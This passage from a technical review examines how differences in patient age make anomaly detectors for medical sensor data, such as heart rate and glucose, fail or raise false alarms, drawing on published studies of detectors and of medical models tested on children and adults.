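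Age, illness and sensor type all affect what a normal reading looks like, and any of these may be missing from the detector's inputs. Lu and colleagues mention such hidden variables as a possible cause of concept drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "context drift" for a change in such a variable that alters the data. Whether P(Y|X) has changed therefore depends partly on which variables X includes. If developers add the missing variable to the inputs, an apparent change in P(Y|X) can turn out to be a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X).

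### Is "concept drift" the right name?

The term "concept drift" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Leung and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y|X). Brosten and Moreno-Torres and colleagues also define it narrowly, but add conditions about what must stay the same. Lu and colleagues mention that some researchers treat concept drift as only one kind of dataset shift, but they use the broad meaning, any change in P(X, Y) over time, partly because a growing number of publications do. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* also defines it broadly.

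Some works use both meanings of concept drift. Gama and colleagues open their survey by saying that the term primarily refers to a changing relation between input and target, but their formal definition covers any change in the joint distribution. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of detectors for computer-controlled machinery, moves from the narrow meaning to the broad one within a paragraph.

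Authors who use the broad meaning usually call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift". *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists "covariate drift", "sampling shift", "temporary drift" and "feature change" as other names for virtual drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues propose "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X), but Hinder and colleagues report that some authors use it for any abrupt change and keep "concept drift" for slow ones.

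The definitions vary so much that almost any of these names could describe the change from senior to young patients. Under an older definition by Cieslak and Chawla, even covariate shift involves a change in P(Y|X) caused by a hidden variable, which fits the example if age is the hidden variable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who include Chawla, quote this definition in their survey but reject it. The original meaning of virtual drift fits the example even better. According to Gama and colleagues, Widmer and Kubat introduced the term in 1993 for an apparent change that comes from an incomplete description of the data, while the concept itself stays the same. A detector that receives heart rates without ages has such an incomplete description.

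The term "concept drift" is defensible as a statement about probabilities. It fits the broad definition because the joint distribution differs between the two age groups. It can also fit the narrow definition if the detector doesn't take age as an input, because P(Y|X) can then differ between the groups too. The detectors of Elnawawy and colleagues probably don't take age as an input, since it is not among the main features they list for their dataset.

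The word "drift" fits a new age group poorly, because the surveys define it as a change over time. In an example from Gama and colleagues, a news reader who was looking for a home buys one and starts looking for a holiday destination, so articles about houses stop being relevant. Using a detector for older adults on children is more like giving one reader's news filter to another reader. Neither reader's interests have changed, but the filter is wrong from the first article. A hospital that monitored the children's ward for drift might find none, because the readings there could be stable.

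"Distribution shift", the term *ROAST* uses, is therefore the safer name for the senior-to-young example. "Subpopulation shift" is more precise if the training data include both age groups and only their shares differ between training and use. "Concept drift" suits the recovering patient better, because that patient's normal readings change over time and recorded age does not explain the change.

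## Why a detector trained on older patients can fail on younger ones

Elnawawy and colleagues do not explain why a move from senior to young patients would cause a failure, but the way anomaly detectors work suggests an argument with four premises:

1. The detector learns its normal region from the readings of its training patients.
2. Normal readings differ between age groups.
3. The detector does not know a patient's age and does not adjust for it in any other way.
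4. The threshold stays the same after training.

A detector's error rates change with its patients' ages if it learned what is normal from its training patients, its thresholds stay fixed, normal readings differ enough between age groups, and it can't account for age. The first two conditions are true of static detectors by design. The third depends on the signal and the ages, since a gap of three beats per minute between groups matters little if normal readings vary by twenty. The fourth depends on what other inputs the detector has when it isn't given the patient's age.

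### Normal readings at different ages

Heart rate is a good example of the problem if the younger patients are children. Textbooks usually give a normal resting range of 60 to 100 beats per minute for adults and roughly 100 to 160 for infants, so the two ranges barely overlap. Doctors therefore judge a child's heart rate against a chart for the child's age. Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, drew such charts from 1,454,372 heart rates of patients under 16 in South Korea. They used only patients with a normal body temperature, because fever also speeds up the heart. *Heart Rate and Blood Pressure Centile Curves and Distributions by Age* has charts for critically ill children from birth to 18, with a separate set for the first 30 days of life.

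Published norms for the same age can also disagree. In *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database*, the median heart rate of infants was 9 to 16 beats per minute higher than in earlier work by O'Leary and colleagues, and the 95th centile (the value that 95% of infants stay below) was 13 to 24 higher. Even a detector that received a child's age would therefore need training data from similar children in a similar setting.

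A fixed limit on breathing rate can fit poorly even within the age group it is meant for. Pediatric Advanced Life Support, a widely taught guideline for emergency care, gives a lower limit for infants. In the emergency department data, this limit was about equal to the median rate by seven months of age, so about half of the infants of that age breathed more slowly than the guideline recommends. Breathing rate also depends on whether a child is awake, and *Normal Percentiles for Respiratory Rate in Children* (Herbert, Pearn and Wilson, 2020) charts 320 awake and 94 sleeping children separately.

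A detector trained on older patients is less likely to fail on 30-year-olds than on children, because resting heart rate changes much less between 30 and 70 than it does during childhood. Maximum heart rate does fall with age, though. A common rule of thumb estimates it as 220 minus age, which gives 190 at 30 and 150 at 70. A detector trained on 70-year-olds might therefore accept a 30-year-old's heart rate at rest but flag it during a run.

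Glucose differs between older and younger adults too, but probably not by much. In *Glycemic Variability and Control by CGM in Healthy Older and Young Adults*, researchers averaged five days of sensor readings from 27 older and 34 young adults. The older adults had higher mean glucose at every hour of the day and larger rises in the morning, at noon and in the evening. The spread of the readings was similar in both groups.

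For scale, *Defining Continuous Glucose Monitor Time in Range in a Large, Community-Based Cohort* reports a mean glucose of 114.5 mg/dL in people with normal glucose control, whose mean age was 58.8, and 123.1 mg/dL in people with prediabetes, a difference of only 8.6 mg/dL. People with type 1 diabetes have far larger glucose swings. Their glucose also depends on how much insulin they take and when, so treatment could hide or reverse the age difference found in healthy adults.

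### What a fixed region does to the error rates

The invented heart rates from the earlier example show what happens when the difference is large. Older adults have a mean of 70 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 10, and children have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 12. A region that holds the middle 95% of the older adults' readings extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of their mean:

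70 ± 1.96 × 10, or 50.4 to 89.6

The children's mean of 95 is above this region's upper limit of 89.6. The limit is 0.45 standard deviations below the mean, since (89.6 − 95) / 12 = −0.45, and about 67% of a bell curve lies above that point. The detector therefore flags about 67% of the children's normal readings. With a reading every five minutes, that is about 194 false alarms a day for a child, compared with 14 for an older adult.

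The detector can also miss attacks. Suppose an attacker lowers each of a child's readings by 25 beats per minute, so that they average 70 and keep their standard deviation of 12. The false readings are centred on the older adults' mean, and the detector would accept the 90% or so that fall inside the region, even though it would reject most of the child's real readings.

One remedy is to train on both groups. The region would then cover the normal readings of each, from 50.4 (the older adults' lower limit) to 118.5 (the children's upper limit).

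| | Region from older adults (50.4 to 89.6) | Region for both groups (50.4 to 118.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults' normal readings flagged | 5% | 2.5% |
| Children's normal readings flagged | 67% | 2.5% |
| Older adults' readings raised to around 100, missed | 15% | 97% |
| Children's readings lowered to around 70, missed | 90% | 95% |

The wider region eliminates the false alarms but makes the detector almost useless. A heart rate of 100 is ordinary for a child, so a detector without the patient's age as an input has to treat it as normal in an older adult too. Detection falls most for older adults. The detector caught 85% of the attacks that raised their readings before the training data included children, and 3% afterwards.

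Loosening the threshold has a similar effect. If the operator widened the original region evenly around 70 until the detector flagged only 5% of the children's normal readings, the region would run from about 25 to 115. The detector would then miss nearly all of the children's lowered readings and 93% of the older adults' raised ones.

These numbers come from a very large difference, 2.5 times the older adults' standard deviation. The next table covers smaller differences, assuming that the new patients' readings are higher on average but vary as much as the training patients' readings, and that the attacker moves each reading by three standard deviations.

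| How much higher the new group's mean is | Normal readings flagged | Raised readings caught | Lowered readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 8% | 94% | 71% |
| 1 standard deviation | 17% | 98% | 52% |
| 2 standard deviations | 52% | 99.9% | 17% |

A difference of half a standard deviation would be hard to notice from the false alarms alone, but it reduces recall from 85% to 71% for attacks that lower the readings. Recall improves for attacks that raise them, because the new patients' normal readings are closer to the upper limit and a smaller increase takes them over it.

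If the new group's readings are lower instead, the last two columns change places. The detector will then miss more raised glucose readings, which are the dangerous ones, if younger patients have lower glucose than the older patients in the training data, as the healthy young adults did. The young patients might hardly notice a problem, because a small difference causes few extra false alarms.

### How the three detectors respond

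The interval from 50.4 to 89.6 is a simplification. None of the three detectors in the glucose papers uses a simple pair of limits, but each can still make the same mistakes.

The distance-based version of kNN gives a high score to a reading with few stored readings nearby. Among 1,000 normal readings from the older adults, about 40 lie within any one-beat interval near 70, but fewer than two lie within one near 95, which is about average for a child. The seven nearest neighbours of a child's average reading are therefore roughly 20 times as far away as those of a reading of 70. A child's ordinary heart rate gets a high score, and a false reading of 70 from a child gets one of the lowest scores possible.

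The 2025 classifier, which takes a vote among labelled examples, would fail in a different way. If its training data contained equal numbers of normal readings from older adults and false readings around 100, about 95% of the examples near a heart rate of 95 would be false. The classifier would therefore almost always label the child's average reading as manipulated.

**One-class SVM.** In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues used a kernel that shrinks towards zero as two readings move apart:

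k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ(xᵢ − x)²)

Here γ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. If a reading is far from all the training readings, every term in the sum Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) is close to zero, so f(x) is close to −ρ and the detector flags the reading. With ν at 0.5, as in both papers, an idealised region would hold the middle half of the older adults' readings, from 63.3 to 76.7. It would flag 50% of their normal readings and 94% of the children's. The 2025 paper used a sigmoid kernel, which depends on the product of two readings rather than the distance between them, so its behaviour far from the training data is harder to predict.

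**MAD-GAN** searches for an artificial series that resembles the real one. A generator trained on older adults produces series that vary around 70, so its best copy of a child's series may be too low throughout and leave a large residual. If an attacker lowers the child's series to around 70, the generator can copy it more easily.

The generator might also copy the child's real series quite well, even though it never trained on children. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) point out that a detector trained to rebuild healthy brain scans is not guaranteed to remove an anomaly from a diseased one, although developers assume it can produce only healthy scans. A generator with the same weakness would cause fewer false alarms for children but also more missed attacks.

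Outlier exposure, which adds attacked readings to the training data in *ROAST*, makes the outcome even less certain. The kNN version in that paper learns without labels, so it stores the added readings with the rest. A child's heart rate of 95 could then have many close neighbours, all of them false readings from older adults. The detector might therefore accept the child's reading, but it would also accept many attacks near 100.

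### Other signals and personal baselines

A detector may be able to infer something about a patient's age from its other inputs. Children have faster heart and breathing rates than adults, and a detector trained on all ages could learn that the two go together. A detector trained only on older adults cannot learn this, and adding breathing rate makes it wrongly flag more children. If breathing rate also differed by 2.5 standard deviations and varied independently of heart rate, a detector that flags readings outside an oval region holding 95% of the older adults' readings would flag about 87% of the children's, up from 67% with heart rate alone.

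Comparing each patient's readings with that patient's own average is a better answer to the argument. A detector could subtract the average from each reading and learn how far readings normally differ from it. An older adult who goes from an average of 70 to 80 and a child who goes from an average of 95 to 105 would then look the same to the detector.

Suppose every older adult in the example has an average of 70 and every child an average of 95, so the variation within each age group comes only from changes in each patient's readings. If the detector compares each reading with the patient's own average, the normal range learned from older adults extends 19.6 beats either side of that average. The detector then flags about 10% of the children's normal readings instead of 67%, and misses about 33% of their lowered readings instead of 90%. Its false alarm rate is still higher for children than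 for older adults because children's readings have a larger standard deviation. A personal baseline removes most of these errors, provided that age mainly changes a patient's average.

Age can also change how readings vary over time. In the glucose comparison, the older adults had larger rises during the day than the young adults. Even if each person's average is subtracted as a baseline, a detector trained on the older adults might accept a false rise in a young person that a detector trained on young adults would flag. Calculating the baseline also requires some genuine readings from the new patient, and if an attack is already under way, the false readings become part of the baseline.

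The detectors in the glucose papers use some information about change over time. MAD-GAN scores twelve time steps together, and the LSTM autoencoder in *ROAST* uses windows of ten. Such a detector might flag the jump if an attacker suddenly lowered a child's recorded heart rate from 95 to 70, although it would accept a steady 70. But neither paper describes subtracting each patient's own average, so the detectors probably still depend on the absolute level of the readings.

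### Changing the mix of ages in the training data

The most direct test of the argument is to change only the ages of the training patients, keeping the detector and the amount of training data fixed. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) did this for chest X-rays in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*. They trained detectors on X-rays without findings, then used them to look for signs of disease in new ones. They defined "young" as 31 or under and "old" as 61 or over, and left out everyone in between to make the contrast clearer.

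The researchers built training sets from three large public collections and varied the share of old patients from 0% to 100%, with young patients making up the rest. The test sets contained equal numbers of old and young patients and equal numbers of normal and diseased images. They trained each detector ten times with different random starting points, and confirmed the pattern with a second type of detector.

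They also needed a measure that would reveal unequal false alarms. The usual one, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Calculated for each group separately, it can look good for both groups even if one of them has much higher scores throughout and needs a different threshold. Meissen and colleagues therefore calculated recall over all patients and the false-alarm rate for one group s:

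sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P(FPR_s⁻¹(x)) dx

TPR_P is the recall in the whole population, FPR_s is the false-alarm rate in the group, and FPR_s⁻¹(x) is the threshold at which the group's false-alarm rate equals x. One minus this area is the group's false-alarm rate averaged over all levels of overall recall. If the area falls by 0.05, the group therefore has five more false alarms per 100 normal images, averaged over those levels.

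The result changed almost linearly with the share of old patients in the training set. With that share counted from 0 to 1, the slope was 0.040 for old patients and −0.074 for young ones. Replacing an all-young training set with an all-old one therefore added about seven false alarms per 100 normal images of young people, averaged in this way. The results from these two extremes were enough to estimate the result for any mix of ages, with an average error of about 0.006.

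This is good evidence that the ages of the training patients affect an unsupervised detector in the direction the argument predicts. The effect is much smaller than in the heart-rate example, although that example compares older adults with children and gives the detector only one number. The evidence also comes from detecting disease in X-rays rather than attacks on a series of vital signs. An attacker, unlike a disease, can choose false readings that look normal for the training patients.

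When the training data contained equal numbers of old and young patients, the detector still did better on old patients in two of the three datasets and on young patients in the third. Meissen and colleagues conclude that some groups are harder for such detectors to learn than others. A hospital could therefore include plenty of young patients in its training data and still get more false alarms for them than for old patients.

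A detector's false-alarm rate can vary with age even when its training data cover a wide range of ages. Frotscher and colleagues trained six detectors on nearly 3,000 brain scans of each of two types, from healthy people aged 6 to 89. They set a fixed threshold for each detector using about 92 other scans, then tested the detectors on a separate set of healthy people. The false-alarm rate rose with age for all six detectors. The researchers attribute this to the detectors flagging normal changes in the ageing brain as disease.

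In this case the detectors did worse on older patients, possibly because much of the training data came from younger people. Two datasets, one of young adults and one of children and adolescents, supplied 1,739 of the training scans, or nearly 60%. But Frotscher and colleagues did not vary the mix of ages, so they cannot separate its effect from that of any greater variation among older brains. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, because most of the detectors performed almost as well after the researchers cut the training set to 3% of its size.

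Age had less effect on how well the detectors found disease. In a set of brain tumour scans, five of the six detectors marked the tumours about equally well at all ages. A tumour can look so different from healthy tissue that a small change in what counts as normal makes no difference. A falsified glucose reading doesn't stand out in this way, because the attacker keeps it within the range of genuine readings.

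In another brain-scan experiment, *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on 434 scans of healthy white women, all from one manufacturer's scanners, and used it to look for Alzheimer's disease. They then changed one factor at a time, such as the patients' sex or the make of scanner. Performance changed considerably, but differences in age did not explain the drops. For example, the detector made larger errors on men's scans than on women's, even at the same ages.

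The experiment did not deliberately vary age, and everyone came from an Alzheimer's study with mostly older participants, so it cannot show that moving from older to younger patients would be harmless. It does show that a difference between two age groups may have another cause, such as different scanners or a different share of men.

The results for men also show why a fixed threshold matters. Men with and without Alzheimer's had higher scores than the women in the training data. Comparing men with Alzheimer's to healthy women raised the AUROC from about 65% to 87%, but comparing them to healthy men gave 62%. The higher figure came partly from the detector picking out men rather than the disease. A test that compares healthy older adults with attacked younger ones could go wrong in the same way, because the detector might be responding to the patients' younger age rather than the attack.

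### The risk profiler also depends on age

A detector can fail on younger patients even if its training data include some, because the risk profiler determines which patients' data the detector learns from. The profiler's severity weights, its patient groups and the range of its simulated attack all depend on the population.

The 2025 severity table gives its largest coefficient, 64, to an attack that makes low glucose look high. The table is the same for every patient, although low glucose is not equally dangerous at every age. Doctors set a separate target for how much time older or high-risk patients may spend with low glucose. *Advantages of Continuous and Non-Invasive Glucose Monitoring in the Geriatric Population* cites research on 35 people with type 2 diabetes whose glucose was too low only 0.8% of the time, which still did not meet that target. A table made for older adults might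 therefore give hidden low glucose a larger coefficient than one made for young adults, which would change the risk profiles.

The weights in *ROAST* come from a regression, so a different age group could produce different weights. In the published experiments, this would not change which patients the profiler selects, because all patients in a dataset share a single weight, and changing it would scale every distance between profiles by the same factor. If two or more signs were altered, the relative weights would matter, and a regression on older adults might put most of the weight on a sign that matters less in younger patients.

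Age affects the groups themselves more directly. The *ROAST* score is based on the squared difference between the false reading and the real one. For heart rate, the URET attack may use false values between 120 and 140 beats per minute, and the weight is 4.52. The scores below assume a false value of 130.

| Patient | Real heart rate | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult | 70 | 60 | 16,272 |
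| Child | 95 | 35 | 5,537 |
| Infant | 130 | 0 | 0 |

The child's score is about a third of the older adult's only because a child's heart normally beats faster. In a mixed-age population, the profiler would therefore tend to put children in the "less vulnerable" group, sorting patients by age while appearing to sort them by resistance to attack. Training the detector on that group would leave older adults out of the training data.

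This problem depends on the attack. If the attack uses false values from a fixed range, patients whose normal readings are closest to that range get the lowest scores. FGSM instead moves readings by a fixed step, 20 mg/dL in the glucose tests, so patients with different normal levels would get similar scores.

The range from 120 to 140 is also a poor choice for infants. If infants' normal heart rates follow a bell curve and about 95% of them fall within the textbook range of 100 to 160, the mean is 130 and the standard deviation is about 15, so roughly half of normal readings lie between 120 and 140. The simulated attack would often replace one normal heart rate with another, and outlier exposure would add normal readings to the training data labeled as attacks. No detector could learn to distinguish these simulated attacks from normal readings by heart rate alone.

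Elnawawy and colleagues chose ranges that were plausible for the patients in their data and do not claim that these ranges suit infants. The limits for false glucose values and pacemaker rates also depend on the highest values recorded in those patients. Anyone who profiles a new age group would have to set these limits again before simulating the attack.

### The patients that ROAST left out

The best evidence against the argument comes from *ROAST* itself. Its detectors learn only from patients in the less vulnerable group, so the other patients are in a similar position to a new age group. Average recall for the more vulnerable group rose from 0.65, when the detectors learned from normal readings of all patients, to 0.71, when they learned from the less vulnerable group and the added attacks. Recall for the less vulnerable group was almost the same, at 0.72. If a narrow choice of training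 patients harmed everyone else, recall should have fallen for the patients left out.

The smaller 2025 experiment had a similar outcome. Elnawawy and colleagues trained detectors on the three selected patients, tested them separately on the other nine, and reported detection rates similar to those for the selected three. They say the approach needs more testing before anyone can be confident that it generalises.

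These results show that a detector can catch attacks on a patient without training on that patient's group. They are weaker evidence about age, because the profiler grouped patients by the attack's effect. The two groups may differ little in age, and neither paper gives results by age. The excluded patients also came from the same datasets as the selected ones, and often had the same sensors and kind of care.

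The argument also implies that recall should rise for some attacks. In the heart-rate example, the detector trained on older adults catches 85% of their readings when an attacker raises them by 30 beats per minute. It catches 99.8% of children's readings raised by the same amount, because it flags almost any high reading. Measured by recall alone, the detector works better on children, but it also flags two thirds of their normal readings.

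Elnawawy and colleagues report recall for the two groups but not false-alarm rates. Their explanation of one result suggests that these rates may differ. They say kNN lost precision on OhioT1DM because, after the selection, it flagged normal readings from the excluded patients more often. They describe the increase as slight, but if the argument is right, this is the kind of error to expect for patients missing from the training data.

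As with *ROAST*'s headline gain, some of the improvement may also come from the added attacks and not from the choice of patients.

Finally, both figures are averages over 60 combinations of three datasets, four attacks and five detectors. Recall can rise by 0.06 on average even if it falls sharply in some combinations, for example by 0.30 in ten of them, as long as it rises by 0.132 in the other fifty. A hospital uses one detector on one kind of data, so it would need the recall and false-alarm rate for its own combination, both broken down by age.

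## What tests across age groups have found

Researchers have often tested medical models on age groups that were not in the training data. Nearly all of these models are supervised classifiers, which learn from examples labelled with the right answer, such as "seizure" or "no seizure". Anomaly detectors learn mainly from normal examples, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how they perform on a new age group.

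A model can do badly on a new age group because it learned the wrong patterns for those patients, or because those patients are hard for any model to predict. To separate these causes, researchers need to train a second model on the new age group and test both models on the same patients from that group. The difference in performance is the transfer loss. Many studies report only how much worse a model does on the new group than on the group it was trained on, which mixes the two causes.

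### Seizures and sleep

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network on children and another on adults, then tested each on both groups. The networks are designed to detect the start of a seizure in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The first was trained on data from 5,076 patients at a children's hospital, and the second on data from 7,363 patients at Stanford Hospital. The study separated the groups by hospital rather than by a stated age limit.

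They measured performance by AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks clips with a seizure above clips without one, regardless of the threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A "point" is 0.01.

| Length of EEG clip | Child-trained model on children | Its loss on adults | Adult-trained model on adults | Its loss on children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 0.91 | 26 points | 0.82 | 4 points |
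| 60 seconds | 0.93 | 7 points | 0.94 | 14 points |

The child-trained model lost far more performance than the adult-trained one with 12-second clips, but less with 60-second clips. Differences between children's and adults' seizures may explain part of this. Saab and colleagues suggest that adults more often have seizures that begin in one part of the brain and develop slowly, while children more often have seizures that involve the whole brain and are easier to recognise quickly. A child-trained model given only 12 seconds may rely on a sudden pattern that many adult seizures lack, whereas 60-second clips would include more of the slow development. The adult-trained model may in turn learn to rely on that development in long clips and miss children's seizures that don't have it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

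The size of the reversal also depends on the baseline for each loss, which the wording of the result leaves unclear. If each loss is a drop from the model's score on its own age group, the child-trained model scored about 0.65 on adults with short clips, 17 points below the adult-trained model, and the adult-trained model scored about 0.78 on children, 13 points below the child-trained model. The transfer losses would then be fairly similar. If each loss is instead the difference between the two models on the same patients, the child-trained model scored about 0.56 on adults, little better than guessing.

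The children's test set contained 52 seizures, so by a standard formula an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 8 points. Chance could easily explain a loss of 4 points, but not a loss of 26.

Besides age, the groups also differed in who marked the seizures in the training data, because the two hospitals used different staff. Saab and colleagues tested a change of hospital separately, using 60-second clips. Their Stanford model was 4 points worse on recordings from Temple University Hospital than a model trained there. The Temple model was 24 points worse on Stanford recordings than the Stanford model, perhaps partly because it was trained on far fewer recordings. A change of hospital and dataset can therefore lower performance by more than the 7 and 14 points lost between age groups at the same clip length.

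*Age-integrated artificial intelligence framework for sleep stage classification* reports a similar test with EEGs, using one model trained on a younger group, one on an older group and one on everybody. The age-specific models were generally more accurate on their own age group than on the other. The younger-group model was about as accurate as the model trained on everybody, but the older-group model was significantly less accurate. Training only on patients of the right age is therefore not always best, especially if those patients differ a lot from one another.

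Some age groups are difficult even for models trained on them. In *Influence of Channel Selection and Subject's Age*, researchers divided young sleepers into 19 groups by year of age, from infants to those aged 18 and over, and trained and tested a separate model on each. Infants had the lowest scores in every sleep stage, and in the lightest stage their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was close to zero. If a model trained on adults scores badly on infants, the adult training data may therefore not be the cause.

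### Adult-trained models on children's images

A healthy child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors allow a larger heart on a child's X-ray before they call it enlarged. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, tested whether models trained on adults would mistake this normal difference for disease. They trained four neural networks to recognise an enlarged heart, each on a different collection of mostly adult chest X-rays. They set each network's threshold to give the best balance of recall and false alarms on adult images, then tested the networks on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam.

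The networks wrongly reported an enlarged heart more often the younger the children were. The correlation between age and the false-alarm rate was −0.928 after adjusting for each network's overall rate. A correlation this close to −1 means the rate rose very regularly as age fell, but it does not measure how large the rise was. Among healthy adults, the rate showed no consistent trend with age.

Of the studies with labelled data, this one most closely matches the situation described in the argument about fixed normal regions, because the children are healthy, their normal measurements differ from adults', and the threshold comes from adults. All the children come from one dataset, so a difference between hospitals cannot by itself produce a trend from age 10 down to age 0. Erdman and colleagues adjusted the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones, and the false alarms remained.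 Image contrast is therefore an unlikely cause, although other aspects of how staff take images of babies could still contribute. The test included only healthy children, so it did not measure recall or AUROC, and the networks might still rank sick children above healthy ones of the same age.

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tested adult-designed imaging models on patients under 21 without retraining. All but two reported worse performance in children, and performance was worst in children aged two or under. One study compared a program's outlines of the lungs on chest X-rays with correct outlines, using the Dice score, which is 100% for a perfect overlap. The program scored 95.4% on adults, 93.8% at ages 11 to 18, 83.2% at ages 2 to 11 and 36.8% below age two.

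In that example, performance on teenagers was almost the same as on adults. "Children" is too broad a group for a single estimate of how much worse a model will do.

Disease can also differ between the groups. Two systems for finding lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans, had lower recall in children than in adults. One had a recall of 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children, and the other 95.5% and 53.1%. The researchers attributed the difference to the size of the nodules, which averaged 5.4 mm in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. If they are right, the systems might do just as badly on adults with small nodules.

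Equipment settings also have a large effect. Another nodule detector found 39% of the nodules in patients aged 12 to 18 on CT images with 1 mm slices, but 26% with 3 mm slices. When the researchers left out nodules smaller than the software was built to find, the share found at 1 mm rose to 68%, the bottom of the range reported for adults. Nodule size and slice thickness may therefore explain most of the apparent age effect in this case.

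Some adult-trained models work about as well in children as in adults. One example in Laborie and colleagues is a program for judging whether thyroid nodules are cancerous, which had an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.929 in children and 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier adult studies. Commercial software for outlining organs in the head and neck also worked about equally well in both groups, as long as patients lay in a standard position.

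#### Ranking or threshold?

A model can rank patients from a new age group well and still make many errors because its threshold is wrong. Moving the threshold is much easier than retraining the model, so it matters whether the ranking or the threshold has failed. One study in the review tested both, using commercial software that detects four conditions on chest X-rays. In children as a whole, the AUROC, which measures ranking, was between 0.973 and 0.996. But at the adult threshold, the software found only half of the collapsed lungs in children aged two or under. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 11% raised this to 60%.

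Most of the problem remained, so the threshold was not its main cause. The AUROC was excellent across all the children, but the model may still have ranked the youngest much less accurately. Determining whether a new threshold will be enough therefore requires the AUROC for the affected age group.

### How few children there are in the data

Developers often train on adult data because public datasets include few children. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 public medical imaging datasets, of which 117 gave enough information about age. Children made up 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in those datasets, or less than 1%, but children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. The shortage varies by type of image, with about 6 adult images for every image of a child in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray and about 300 in both CT and MRI.

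Children are also scarce in the best-known collections of chest X-rays. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, put their share at less than 1% in the NIH and MIMIC-CXR collections, less than 2% in CheXpert and about 3% in PadChest.

Missing age data makes the shortage harder to correct. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that reused images from older public ones. Eight of them left out patients' ages, even though their sources had recorded them. A developer who uses such a dataset cannot check a model's errors by age or add age as an input.

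Labels on medical devices give little indication of whether an AI product has been tested on children. According to Erdman and colleagues, only 17% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are labelled for use in children, and even those may not have been tested on them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI products labelled for children in 2024. Developers had included children in the validation data for 28 of these products and had used only adults for 22. There was no information on the validation data for the other 99.

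For movement data, older people are the missing group. Most public collections come from younger adults who perform set activities under supervision.

### Training on a wide range of ages

Some datasets include both children and adults, so researchers can compare age groups while keeping the hospitals the same. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, used two such datasets and three others to study dengue. Their main model was a logistic regression that estimates the probability of dengue from a patient's age, white blood cell count and platelet count. They fitted it to each dataset and tested it on the others.

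| Country | Patients | Ages | Share with dengue | AUROC on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 5,726 | 1–15 | 30% | 0.83 |
| Indonesia | 1,486 | 1–98 | 31% | 0.89 |
| Philippines | 1,573 | 1–85 | 16% | 0.85 |
| Thailand | 257 | 6 months–15 | 61% | 0.82 or 0.86, depending on the day of the blood test |
| Malaysia | 368 | adults | 45% | 0.74 |

The models trained only on children did much worse on the two datasets that cover all ages. The lowest AUROC was 0.547, for a model trained in Thailand and tested in Indonesia, where a model trained on local data reached 0.89. The model trained on the Vietnamese dataset, the largest of the five, also did badly, so a shortage of training data does not explain the pattern.

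When Lu and colleagues then removed everyone aged 16 or over from the Indonesian and Philippine test data, the AUROC of the child-trained models rose. The hospitals and laboratories were the same, so at least part of the loss came from the patients' ages.

Models trained on all ages kept an AUROC above 0.75 on the Vietnamese and Thai children, which supports training on a wide range of ages. But the Malaysian model, trained only on adults, also worked well on those children, so a model can sometimes work on an age group missing from its training data.

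The asymmetry probably arises because logistic regression assumes that each additional year of age multiplies the odds of dengue by the same factor. If the odds rise by 10% a year in a dataset of children, the model will give a 60-year-old 1.1⁴⁵, or about 73, times the odds of a 15-year-old with the same blood counts, although no patient older than 15 contributed to that estimate. A model trained on adults has to extend its trend by only 15 years to reach a one-year-old. Support vector machines, which do not make this assumption, were less sensitive to differences in age range.

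Including age as an input solved the problem in the earlier heart-rate example because the training data contained both age groups. It probably made the dengue models worse when their training data contained only one age group.

The thresholds caused a separate problem. Lu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.64 for one of the Thai models, in a dataset where 61% of the patients had dengue. In the Philippine data, where 16% did, that threshold balanced recall and the false-alarm rate poorly, even after the ages matched. This is the effect of a prior shift, which matching patients by age cannot remove.

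Adding data from a larger age group does not always improve predictions for the smaller one. Perez de Souza, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Predicting Rare Outcomes*, tried to improve predictions of death among injured children in Tanzania by adding adults to the training data. They combined 911 patients under 18 with 4,011 adults and included terms that let the effect of heart rate or blood pressure on the prediction depend on age. The best three models had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84 in children, no clear improvement on the 0.81 that the research group had reported earlier for a score applied to children alone.

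Every model in this study learned from both adults and children, so the results don't show a failed transfer from one group to the other. In the abstract, the AUROC is lower for children than for adults, but in the detailed results it is higher for children, with adults between 0.71 and 0.74. The test set contained 220 children, of whom only about 15 would have died at the overall death rate, so a gap of a few points in either direction is weak evidence of a real difference.

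### Younger and older adults

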